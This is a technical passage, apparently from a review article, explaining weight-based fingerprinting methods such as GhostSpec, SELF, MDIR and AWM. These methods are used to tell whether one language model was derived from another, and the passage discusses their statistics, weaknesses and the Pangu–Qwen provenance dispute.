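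Another weakness is that an accuser who can choose the tokens can manufacture a match. Zhang, Xu and Zheng used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates, to search for tokens that would make two unrelated models look alike. Over 100 rounds, the similarity between the feature vectors of Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B rose from 28% to 95%, and their pictures became similar too. Fixing the list of tokens before anyone examines the models would prevent this attack, but the SELF method avoids the problem by using no tokens.

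### Singular values

A fingerprint that uses no tokens has to come from the product of Q and K alone. Reordering the model's coordinates also reorders the product's rows and columns, so the product is not quite invariant, but its singular values do not change.

Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors. The matrix in the example,

$$M=W_QW_K^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix},$$

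turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse. Half the ellipse's long axis is the first singular value, and half its short axis is the second. To calculate them, multiply $M^\top$ by $M$ and take the square roots of the eigenvalues:

$$M^\top M=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda_1\approx 8.53,\ \lambda_2\approx 0.47,\qquad \sigma_1\approx 2.92,\ \sigma_2\approx 0.68.$$

Rotating the circle beforehand or the ellipse afterwards doesn't change the length of either axis, and neither does reordering coordinates. Both rewritings therefore leave the list of singular values, called the spectrum, unchanged. So does any $C$, because it leaves the product itself unchanged.

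The spectra of the separate matrices are less reliable fingerprints because rewriting the weights can change them. In the example, the rewriting changed the singular values of the K matrix from 1.62 and 0.62 to 2.85 and 0.35.

Further training changes the product, but a small change to the weights can't change the product's spectrum much. If training adds a matrix $\Delta$ to $M$, no singular value can move by more than the largest singular value of $\Delta$.

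The product has one gap in its protection, which comes from the normalisation weights. If those weights are 1 and 2 in the example and a rewriter multiplies them into $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the product becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&8\end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values of about 8.96 and 0.89. The model has not changed, but its largest singular value is now ten times the smallest instead of about four times. An examiner can close the gap by doing the same multiplication to both models before comparing them.

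| Rewriting | Standard-deviation curve | Singular values of $W_QW_K^\top$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering coordinates or heads | No change | No change |
| Rotating coordinates | Very small change | No change |
| Moving scale between Q and K | Can change completely | No change |
| Multiplying normalisation weights into Q and K | Usually changes | Usually change |

### GhostSpec

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a fingerprint called GhostSpec from these spectra in *Ghost in the Transformer*. They compute the singular values of $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$ in every layer. Because earlier research suggested that fine-tuning mostly affects directions with small singular values, they keep the largest ones and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The distance between two layers is the average squared difference between their rescaled spectra.

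GhostSpec also handles models of different depth better than stretching a curve does. It matches each layer of the shallower model to one layer of the deeper model, in order, with a penalty for each skipped layer. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, contains a duplicated block of Mistral layers. A method of this kind can match Mistral's first 24 layers to SOLAR's first 24 and Mistral's last eight to SOLAR's last eight, skipping the 16 extra copies in between.

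Wang and colleagues tested 55 pairs built around Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. GhostSpec gave high scores to fine-tuned, merged and expanded versions, including a mixture of experts upcycled from Llama 2. Two Sheared-LLaMA models, pruned from Llama-2-7B to 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, scored 0.89 and 0.90. HuRef's PCS was 0 for both because their matrices have different dimensions from Llama-2-7B's. Scaling and reordering Llama-2-7B's weights lowered PCS to 0.60 and 0.39 respectively, while GhostSpec's score stayed at 0.98.

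The paper sums up these results with the F1 score, which combines the share of related pairs a method finds with the share of its matches that are correct. GhostSpec scored 0.987, its best rival 0.961 and PCS 0.901. These scores are possible only if the set had 38 related and 17 unrelated pairs. They correspond to one mistake for GhostSpec, three for the best rival and seven for PCS, so the comparison depends on only a few pairs. Calling every pair related would score 0.82. Wang and colleagues also chose each method's threshold to give the best result on these same pairs, which inflates every method's score.

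Wang and colleagues also applied GhostSpec to Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. It scored 0.93 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 with OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, which NVIDIA fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B. They call this a potential connection that needs further evidence. Their chart supports that caution, because Meta's Llama-2-13B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B, which have no known relationship, scored 0.78 with each other. That is about the same as Pangu's 0.77 with the coding version of Qwen2.5-14B. OpenMath-Nemotron and Yi-1.5-9B, from another company, scored 0.55.

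### SELF

SELF uses only Q and K, and only the first eight layers. From each layer it takes the 256 largest singular values of $W_QW_K^\top$, along with the 256 largest eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$, the factors by which it stretches vectors that keep their direction. Replacing the two matrices with $W_QC$ and $W_K(C^{-1})^\top$ turns $W_Q^\top W_K$ into

$$C^\top\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,(C^\top)^{-1},$$

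which has the same eigenvalues. In the running example, $W_Q^\top W_K$ changes from

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and both have eigenvalues 1 and 2.

The full fingerprint has 4,096 numbers. To compare two models, Zhang, Xu and Zheng scale each layer's lists to a standard length and add up the absolute differences. A low total means a close match, and they treat the models as related if the total is below 24.

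| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| 4-bit quantised copy | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.7 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 16.8 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, before retraining | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 (unrelated) | 34.5 |

CodeLlama is well inside the threshold, although it scored only 0.26 on HuRef's ICS. The pruned model falls just outside the threshold. Retraining brought it closer to Llama 2, which suggests that retraining repaired some of the damage from pruning.

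Zhang, Xu and Zheng tested rewriting by applying a random $C$ to each head in the first eight layers of OPT-1.3B. The model's logits changed by less than 0.001 and the fingerprint by 0.03. Any invertible $C$ works in OPT because the model uses a learned vector for each position instead of rotary encoding. The same rewriting would break a Llama model, but the invariance still holds for Llama because its permitted rewritings are a subset of OPT's. The list of attacks does not include moving the normalisation weights, which would change both the singular values and the eigenvalues.

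On LeaFBench, SELF found 97.9% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 88.8% for HuRef's ICS. Their AUC values were almost the same, at 0.986 and 0.987. SELF's advantage is therefore at low false-positive rates, which matter most when a match could lead to an accusation. Its main failure was dot-v2.7, a merged model with only a small contribution from TinyLlama, and the other methods missed it too.

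SELF's good results depend heavily on which weight matrices and layers it uses. Zhang, Xu and Zheng measured the gap between the most distant related pair of models and the closest unrelated pair. The gap was 11.3 with Q and K from the first eight layers, but −10.3 with the last eight layers and −8.1 with V and O from the first eight. A negative gap means that some unrelated models were closer than some related ones. They had reasons for choosing Q and K and the early layers, including earlier evidence that fine-tuning changes early layers less. But they compared the options on the same models they used to show that SELF works, and they picked the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the best accuracy on LeaFBench. A new set of models would be a fairer test of these settings.

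The theory also gives a weaker guarantee for eigenvalues than for singular values. A small change to a matrix can move an eigenvalue by much more than the size of the change, by a factor that depends on the matrix. For the eigenvalues SELF uses in Llama-2-7B, this factor averages between 21 and 35, depending on the layer, and the largest is 931. But in the experiments, the eigenvalues separated related from unrelated models better than the singular values did, with a gap of 7.5 against 3.7. Fine-tuning evidently does not change the weights in the direction that would move the eigenvalues most.

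### The shape of the spectrum

Zhang, Liu and colleagues reduced each matrix to a single number, using a method based on the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation. According to the theory, training a matrix well gives the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ (the squares of the singular values of $W$) a heavy tail, with a few values far larger than the rest. The tail roughly follows a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues of size $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail.

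To estimate $\alpha$ from $n$ eigenvalues in ascending order, they use the largest half, so that $k=n/2$:

$$\alpha = 1+\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k})}.$$

With eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, the sum is ln(8/2) + ln(4/2), or about 2.08, and $\alpha$ is about 1.96. With 1, 2, 8 and 32, the tail is heavier and $\alpha$ falls to 1.48. The formula uses only ratios of eigenvalues, so multiplying a whole matrix by a constant doesn't change $\alpha$.

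A model's fingerprint is the set of $\alpha$ values for all seven matrices in each layer. As with the standard-deviation method, the score is a correlation across layers, averaged over the kinds of matrix. The correlation uses the rank of each value instead of its size, which makes the score less sensitive to a few extreme layers.

This invariance covers fewer changes than that of a product such as $W_QW_K^\top$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove it for reordering, rotation and a single scale factor applied to a whole matrix. If a rewriter doubles the queries of one attention head, halves its keys and leaves the other heads alone, the spectrum of Q changes shape while $W_QW_K^\top$ stays the same. For V and O, where any invertible matrix $C$ is possible, a rewriter has even more freedom to alter $\alpha$.

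Zhang, Liu and colleagues used the method to sort 128 models derived from eight known bases into families, assigning each model to the base with the most similar fingerprint. They got 126 right, and the errors were mainly between two versions of Mistral-7B.

This task always has a correct answer among the eight, however. An examiner with a suspicious model also needs to know whether it has any of these ancestors at all. The scores are much less helpful for that, as these comparisons of unrelated models with Llama-2-7B show:

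| Unrelated model | Spectral shape | GhostSpec |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B v2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

LLaMA-7B, Meta's predecessor to Llama 2, has a higher spectral-shape score than a copy of Llama-2-7B with half its weights pruned, which scored 0.89. With 70% pruned, the copy scored only 0.40, below every unrelated model in the table. No threshold can therefore separate derived models from unrelated ones. All the models derived from Llama-2-7B by further training alone scored at least 0.97, so the method works much better on models that haven't been pruned or merged.

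GhostSpec's scores are even more surprising, because it made few mistakes in its developers' own tests. Four of the six unrelated models scored 0.80 or more, and all four have the same number of layers and vector size as Llama 2. Wang and colleagues' own two comparisons with other companies' models had given 0.00 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.50 for OPT-6.7B. A fingerprint can seem far more specific than it is when the unrelated models used to test it don't include any that are built very similarly to the original.

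Zhang, Liu and colleagues also used the same fingerprint to predict the benchmark scores of 499 models from their nearest neighbours. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on average. Some of that accuracy may come from neighbours that are related to the model being scored. But if spectral shape also reflects how well a model has learned, two unrelated models of equal ability could have similar spectra.

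For Pangu, the method gave 0.91 with Qwen2.5-14B. The best score outside the Qwen2.5 family was far lower, at 0.30 with Qwen1.5-14B, and Llama-2-13B scored 0.04. GhostSpec also found Qwen2.5 to be the closest family, and its best score outside that family was again far lower, at 0.35 with Yi-1.5-9B. Because both methods measure spectra, though, their agreement is not independent confirmation in the way that a direct match between thousands of columns is.

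### Spectral energy and direction

Chen and colleagues set out to recognise looser relationships, such as that between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, which Alibaba designed together but trained at different sizes. Their first measure, Trace, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values. This is the same as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For a matrix with $N$ weights, average $\bar w$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

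$$\text{Trace}=\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}=\sqrt{N(\sigma^2+\bar w^2)}.$$

When the average is close to zero, Trace is the standard deviation multiplied by $\sqrt N$. The rest of the procedure, which interpolates curves to the same length and correlates them, also resembles the standard-deviation method. Trace has the same weakness, since moving scale between Q and K changes it.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless report very different results for the two methods. They compared 27 pairs of independently trained models with 10 pairs from the same series. Trace separated the groups with an AUC of 0.850, against 0.655 for the standard-deviation method. The two methods' curves should have nearly the same shape for any single kind of matrix, so the improvement must come from the three feed-forward matrices that Trace adds, or from differences in how Chen and colleagues calculated and combined the correlations.

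Their results for the older method matter more for the case against Huawei. Of the 27 independent pairs, five had a standard-deviation correlation of at least 0.927, the average between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B reached 0.956, and Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B 0.952. If the calculation matches the original one, a threshold low enough to flag Pangu would also wrongly flag 19% of these unrelated pairs, far more than the original twelve-model comparison suggested. This confirms that the curves alone could not have settled the dispute.

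All the models that shared a base scored at least 0.997 on Trace, so the measure cannot distinguish a light fine-tune from a heavy one. To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues take the 256 directions that a matrix stretches most in each model and check how well the two sets line up, concentrating on the worst-aligned directions. A score of 1 means perfect alignment.

In a controlled test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different amounts of the same instruction data. Alignment with the original model was 0.976 after 5,200 examples and 0.889 after 52,000. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B had an alignment of only 0.21 with its base model. Quantising Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered the score to 0.36 without any training, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model has had a lot of training. They tested neither measure against rewriting of the weights,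 and reordering or rotating the coordinates in which the directions lie would break the alignment.

### Spectra of the gate matrices

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) uses only the gate matrix in each feed-forward block, not the attention weights. This matrix controls how strongly each neuron responds to a given token.

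Although they did not test any rewritings, the gate matrix is a sensible choice for resisting them. A rewriter can double a neuron's up weights and halve its down weights without changing the block's output, because the two effects are multiplied together. The gate's output first passes through a curved activation function, so doubling the gate weights does not double the result, and no change elsewhere can cancel it exactly. A rewriter can still reorder neurons or rotate coordinates, but neither affects the gate matrix's singular values. Multiplying the normalisation weights into the matrix would change them, as it does for attention.

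He and colleagues keep the $r$ largest singular values of each gate matrix and divide them by their sum, which gives shares $p_1,\dots,p_r$. They then calculate

$$f=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{r}p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

which is roughly the number of directions that matter. Two equal singular values would give exactly 2. The values 2.92 and 0.68 from the earlier example give about 1.6, because one direction dominates.

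In the last step, He and colleagues divide the layers into eight groups and average $f$ within each, so a model of any size is reduced to eight numbers. The similarity between two models is the squared correlation between their lists of eight. Squaring removes the minus sign, so exactly opposite curves would count as a perfect match. None of their 120 pairs came close to being exact opposites, but a search through a large catalogue might find some that do.

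On a first set of 29 pairs, the lowest score for a related pair was 0.91, for a quantised model, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.23. HuRef's ICS also made no mistakes on this set, which suggests that the pairs were easy.

The larger set had 30 related and 90 unrelated pairs. With the false-positive rate capped at 1%, which allows no false matches among 90 pairs, the method found 15 of the 30 related pairs at $r=32$, 25 at $r=64$, 13 at $r=128$ and 23 at $r=256$. These results show no clear trend, so there is no obvious way to choose $r$ for a new collection of models. At $r=64$, a threshold of 0.9 identified 27 of the related pairs and wrongly flagged four of the unrelated ones.

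Deliberate changes to the gate weights can also lower the score. He and colleagues altered the four strongest directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, limiting the change to 2% of each matrix's size. Similarity to Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.65, while random noise of the same size left it close to 1. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 12%. A gentler version of the attack raised perplexity by only 3% and lowered the similarity to 0.89. They have not yet tested the fingerprint on merged models.

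## Aligning two sets of weights and testing for chance

A similarity score is hard to interpret without scores from many unrelated models to compare it with. Another approach is to match each coordinate of one model to its counterpart in the other, then calculate how often unrelated models would match that well by chance. Zhang and Goldstein do this with MDIR (matrix-driven identification and reconstruction), an early version of which linked Pangu to Qwen2.5-14B.

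### Matching the coordinates

MDIR starts with the two embedding matrices. Because the models may have different vocabularies, it uses only the rows for tokens that both models have, such as common words and word endings. Here is an invented example with three shared tokens and two coordinates:

| Token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 0) | (0.8, 1.7) |
| is | (0, 1) | (0.9, −0.2) |
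| -tion | (1, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) |

Model B is a copy of A. Someone swapped its two coordinates, which turned "the" into (0, 2), and then trained it further, which changed all the numbers a little.

The first step is to multiply the two matrices, $M=E^\top E'$. Each entry of $M$ compares one of A's coordinates with one of B's across all the shared tokens:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2.8&4.2\\2.1&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

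A's first coordinate goes best with B's second (4.2), and A's second with B's first (2.1). But the entries also depend on how large each coordinate's values are and how much the coordinates overlap. MDIR removes these effects with a polar decomposition, which splits a matrix into a stretch and a rotation or reflection, and keeps only the second part:

$$\tilde U=M(M^\top M)^{-1/2}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.33&0.94\\0.94&-0.33\end{pmatrix}.$$

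This is the same as setting all the singular values of $M$ to 1. Of all rotations and reflections, $\tilde U$ brings A's embeddings closest to B's.

MDIR then finds the permutation $P$, a one-to-one pairing of coordinates, that gives the largest sum of matched entries, which is the trace $t=\mathrm{Tr}(P\tilde U^\top)$. Keeping the coordinates in order gives 0.33 − 0.33 = 0, and swapping them gives 0.94 + 0.94, or about 1.89. This is close to the maximum, which is $n$ for $n$ coordinates and 2 here, so MDIR has recovered the swap. Real models have far too many permutations to try one by one, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

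### How well unrelated models match

A close fit between two models is not in itself evidence that they are related. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) searched for the rotation that best mapped one model's weights onto another's, and found that one also aligned models trained independently. With 896 coordinates, a rotation has 400,960 adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost anything fairly well. MDIR instead measures how close the best rotation is to a permutation. There is no obvious reason for the rotation to be close to a permutation unless the models share a set of coordinates.

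Zhang and Goldstein's null hypothesis is that the models are unrelated, in which case they assume $\tilde U$ is equally likely to be any rotation or reflection. Its entries then have a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$. For a permutation chosen in advance, the trace adds up $n$ of them and has a standard deviation of about 1. The chance that it reaches $t$ is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$. But MDIR chooses the best of $n!$ permutations after looking at the data, so the formula multiplies by that number:

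$$p\le n!\,e^{-t^2/2}.$$

The normal distribution is a good approximation for ordinary traces, but the test needs the probability of traces hundreds of standard deviations from zero. To find it, Zhang and Goldstein model the eigenvalues of a random rotation as particles that repel each other on a line, and calculate the energy needed to crowd them towards one end. The calculation confirms the exponent $t^2/2$ for traces up to half the maximum and gives even smaller probabilities above that. The result is exact only as $n$ becomes very large, and they leave out a small correction term, so the formula is least reliable for borderline cases.

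In the two-coordinate example, the formula gives a p-value of about 0.34, and even a perfect match would give 0.27. Strong evidence requires many more coordinates. With 896 coordinates there are about $10^{2258}$ permutations, and the bound stays above 1, where it carries no information, until the trace reaches 101.97, or about 11% of its maximum. At a trace of 102.05, the bound is below 0.001. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, such as Llama-2-7B, the trace has to reach only 6% of its maximum.

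### Replacing a model's tokenizer

To test whether the method would still work with a new vocabulary, Zhang and Goldstein replaced the embedding matrix of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose embeddings have 896 coordinates, with a matrix of zeros for a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. They kept the other weights, then trained the whole model on 12 billion tokens of web text, comparing its embeddings with the original ones during training.

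| Training tokens | Trace | p-value | Coordinates matched to their original position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | not significant | 110 |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | $10^{-4750}$ | 828 |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | $10^{-11813}$ | 896 |
| 8.19 billion | 316.8 | $10^{-19533}$ | 896 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | $10^{-20806}$ | 896 |

The p-values are easiest to check with logarithms. The natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,199. For the first row, $t^2/2$ is 4,465, so the logarithm of the bound is 5,199 − 4,465 = 734, which puts the bound far above 1. For the last row, $t^2/2$ is 53,105, so the logarithm is −47,906. Dividing by ln 10 (about 2.303) gives a bound of about $10^{-20805}$, which agrees with the published figure apart from rounding.

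A trace of 94.5 is about what unrelated models would produce. The largest of 896 random entries in a row is typically around 0.107, so adding up the largest entry from every row would give about 96, or slightly less if no column can be used twice.

The relationship is visible in the later rows even though the new embeddings inherited nothing directly. This is probably because the rest of the network still depended on each coordinate carrying the same kind of information as before, so training produced embeddings that fitted. Replacing the vocabulary therefore hid the relationship only until the new embeddings were trained well enough to show some structure. However, this was a single run of one small model, and every layer above the embeddings started as an exact copy.

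### Why training preserves the coordinates

Rotating all of a model's coordinates together doesn't change its answers, so it doesn't change its loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is zero along any direction in which the loss stays the same. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't push the model along these directions.

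Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its loss depends only on $a^2+b^2$. Moving around a circle centred on zero doesn't change the loss, so the gradient points straight outwards. From (3, 1), a gradient step might lead to (2.7, 0.9). The weights shrink, but their angle from the $a$-axis stays at 18.4 degrees however long training lasts. The random starting weights alone determine this angle, so two models will have the same angle if they share a start and unrelated angles if their starts were separate.

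This is only approximately true with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradient, so at first both weights move by the same amount. A step of 0.3 moves the weights from (3, 1) to (2.7, 0.7), and the angle falls to 14.5 degrees. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that they have no proof for AdamW, but they argue that any optimizer that works must still mostly follow the gradient. They report very strong matches in models that were trained further on trillions of tokens with AdamW.

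Those matches show that AdamW doesn't erase the evidence of a relationship, but it could still make unrelated models match too well. Zhang and Goldstein's proof that $\tilde U$ is uniformly random assumes that one of the embedding matrices consists of independent Gaussian numbers, which is true before training but not after. Plain gradient descent would preserve the uniformity because it treats all rotations alike, but AdamW and the learned normalisation weights act on each coordinate separately. If two unrelated models each developed a few unusually large coordinates, for example, those might pair up and raise the trace slightly. This is a reason for caution with borderline results, but a trace of 325.9 would require a couple of hundred near-perfect accidental matches.

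The available comparisons show no sign of such a problem. Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models of many sizes and types, using a threshold set by the formula rather than tuned on known pairs. MDIR found all the documented relationships, including those involving pruned and upcycled models. It found no significant match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models developed independently by different Chinese companies.

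### Tracing layers and starting points

Once MDIR has matched the coordinates of the embeddings, it can apply the same pairing to the matrices inside the layers. Zhang and Goldstein tested the V matrix of each of SOLAR-10.7B's 48 layers against that of each of Mistral-7B's 32. The matches exactly reproduced SOLAR's documented construction, which is Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. REEF, a method that compares the activations of running models, produced only a blurred pattern.

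MDIR also recovered how Meta pruned the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B to make the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. Meta kept layers 1 to 6, every third layer from 9 to 30, and layers 31 and 32. Using a separate test on feed-forward activations, Zhu and colleagues identified 13 of these 16 layers in the same positions. This agreement is good evidence that both methods identify real correspondences between layers.

Models could also match because they had learned from the same text. To rule this out, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models of 291 million parameters each, combining two random seeds with two datasets, one of general web text and one of mathematics. The embeddings of models with the same seed matched clearly, although they had trained on different data. Models with different seeds did not match significantly, even when they had trained on the same data. MDIR therefore detects shared starting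 weights rather than shared data, at least at this scale. The test included only two pairs with a shared seed and four without, and the training runs were very short by commercial standards.

### AWM

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) matches coordinates in a similar way but produces a similarity score. Several of its authors also worked on HuRef. AWM measures the cosine similarity between each column of one embedding matrix and each column of the other, then pairs the columns with the Hungarian algorithm. It ignores the sign of the similarity when pairing, then flips the columns whose similarity is negative. AWM needs only about 100 shared tokens, while MDIR needs at least as many shared tokens as coordinates, because with fewer, more than one rotation fits equally well.

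AWM then compares the Q and K matrices of each layer. A copier may have rotated the queries and keys within a layer, so AWM uses a score that such rotations don't affect, called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two models' Q matrices, with one row for each matched coordinate. CKA takes the dot product of every pair of rows in $X$, which gives a table $K=XX^\top$, and does the same for $Y$ to get $L=YY^\top$. Rotating the queries changes the rows but not their dot products. After centring the tables, the score is

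$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Ordinary CKA can be badly misleading because the diagonal of each table contains every row's product with itself, which is always positive and usually large, so even unrelated tables resemble each other there. For pure-noise matrices with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, the expected score is about $d/(d+m)$. With 200 rows and 8,192 columns this is 0.976, the same value that *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports for unrelated representations of that size. For a Q matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, noise would score about 0.5.

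AWM avoids this with an unbiased version of CKA, which sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the rest of the formula to compensate, so the expected score for unrelated matrices is close to zero. When Zeng and colleagues switched back to ordinary CKA, the average gap between fine-tuned and unrelated models fell from 356 to 18 standard deviations.

The test of AWM used 60 related pairs of models, ten for each of six kinds of modification, and 90 unrelated pairs formed from 20 independently trained models. No unrelated pair scored above 1.5%, and AWM separated the two groups perfectly. With at most 1% of unrelated pairs wrongly flagged, HuRef found 87% of the related pairs and the standard-deviation method found 75%. An AWM comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

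Zeng and colleagues report the results for related pairs as Z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a pair exceeds the average unrelated pair:

| Derived model | Base model | AWM | HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (fine-tuned) | Llama-2-7B | 355 | 44 |
| Llemma (700 billion further tokens) | Llama-2-7B | 250 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (5.5 trillion further tokens) | Qwen2.5-7B | 135 | 0.6 |
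| Pruned 1B model | Llama-3-8B | 12 | 0.3 |

These numbers make the weakest match, the pruned model, look safer than it is. A similarity of 100% has a Z-score of about 355, so one standard deviation is 0.28 percentage points. The pruned model's Z-score of 12 therefore corresponds to a similarity of about 3.8%, not far above the 1.5% of the closest unrelated pair, two versions of OpenLLaMA.

The Z-scores also cannot be converted into p-values with the normal distribution, because extreme scores are evidently more common than it predicts. The OpenLLaMA pair has a Z-score of about 4. If the scores were normally distributed, a score that high would occur only once in about 30,000 unrelated pairs, yet it occurred among 90. A p-value can instead be calculated by counting the unrelated pairs that score at least as high as the pair being tested, but with 90 unrelated pairs it cannot be below 1/91,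 or about 0.011.

AWM's matching step should also fail if a copier rotates the model's coordinates. It checks only for reordering, sign changes and a common scale factor, because Zeng and colleagues argue that the normalisation layers prevent rotation. Zhu and colleagues show that a copier can still rotate the coordinates by first moving the normalisation weights into neighbouring matrices. After that, no column of the original embedding matrix has a single counterpart in the copy. The first stage of MDIR has the same weakness. Zhang and Goldstein suggest keeping the fitted rotation in such cases and checking whether it also aligns the matrices inside the layers, though they expect their current method to miss some disguises.

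### Exact p-values from shuffled neurons

Zhu and colleagues use the arbitrary order of neurons in a feed-forward block to calculate how likely a match is to arise by chance, so they need no theory of random rotations. Random initialization favors no position, and standard optimizers, including Adam, apply the same rule to every neuron. Training was therefore just as likely to produce the same model with its neurons in any other order.

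Shuffling a model's weights gives an examiner as many comparison models as needed, with very little computation. In the simplest test, Zhu and colleagues shuffle one model 99 times and measure how far each shuffled copy is from the second model. If the unshuffled original is closer than all 99 copies, the p-value is 1/100. The copies contain the same weight values as the original in a different order, so similarities in the overall size or spread of the two models' weights affect every comparison equally.

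The p-value is exact if the second model's developers started from their own random weights, whatever else they did. This is true even if they distilled their model from the first model's answers, because shuffling the first model's neurons would not have changed those answers.

Ninety-nine shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster test. They match the neurons of the two models by the similarity of their up weights, and check whether neurons tend to match others in the same position. With $h$ neurons, and $d_i$ as the distance between neuron $i$'s position and its match's, the rank correlation is

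$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

If four neurons match positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, $r$ is 1. If they match positions 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared distances add up to 10 and $r$ is 0. For unrelated models every order is equally likely, so the p-value can be calculated from $r$ and $h$. Each layer's neurons can be shuffled separately, so the layers' p-values are independent and the test can combine them.

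Zhu and colleagues applied this to 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B, which form 69 related and 141 unrelated pairs. All the related pairs had p-values below $2.2\times10^{-308}$, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle. These included pairs with Llemma, whose further training amounted to more than a third of Llama 2's original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama-2-70B.

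Comparing the models' predictions was much less reliable. CodeLlama's next-token probabilities differ more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than those of two unrelated models do.

As a control, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same method, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests at each of four points in training. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, with one below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. The case against Huawei lacked a control like this. The results show that using the same data and method doesn't make independently trained models look related in these tests, at least up to the 18 billion tokens of training used here.

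The positions of the coordinates also contain information that MDIR does not use. After 1.64 billion tokens of the tokenizer experiment, the trace was no better than chance, but 110 of the 896 coordinates matched their original positions. A random permutation leaves one coordinate in place on average, and the probability of 110 or more is below $10^{-178}$. MDIR leaves out position so that it can detect copies whose coordinates have been reordered, but this makes it less sensitive to copies whose coordinates are still in their original order.

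The exact tests, by contrast, fail if someone shuffles the neurons of a copy. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a more robust version, which matches the neurons once by the activations that their gate weights produce and once by those from their up weights, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Anyone who reorders the neurons has to move both sets of weights together, so the matchings still agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be.

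Tests can also use random choices other than the starting weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order in which a developer presented its training data, which should have no connection with an independently trained model. These tests also give exact p-values and don't require the other model's weights. However, they require the first developer's data and its order, which companies are often reluctant to disclose, and either a large amount of text from the other model or the training of several additional models.

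### What an extreme p-value proves

MDIR and the exact tests share the null hypothesis that the two models began from unrelated random weights. Rejecting it rules out coincidence, but neither method shows whether one model came from the other or both came from a third. Two developers who ran the same public code with the same default seed could even start from identical weights, and MDIR would correctly report weight homology although neither had copied the other's model.

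The p-value also doesn't show how much of a model was inherited. StripedHyena-Nous-7B takes some of its layers from Mistral-7B. When Zhu and colleagues compared the first layers of the two models, the p-values for the Q and V matrices were below $10^{-100}$, while those for the gate and up matrices were 0.52 and 0.72. A single figure for the whole model would not have shown this difference.

A smaller p-value also does not mean a closer relationship. MDIR gave a p-value of $10^{-361049}$ for a mixture of experts that Alibaba upcycled from Qwen1.5-1.8B, and $10^{-6918}$ for Llama-3.2-1B and the model Meta pruned it from. Both relationships are documented. The exponent depends heavily on the number of coordinates, so even an exact copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B would reach only about $10^{-172000}$ by the same formula.

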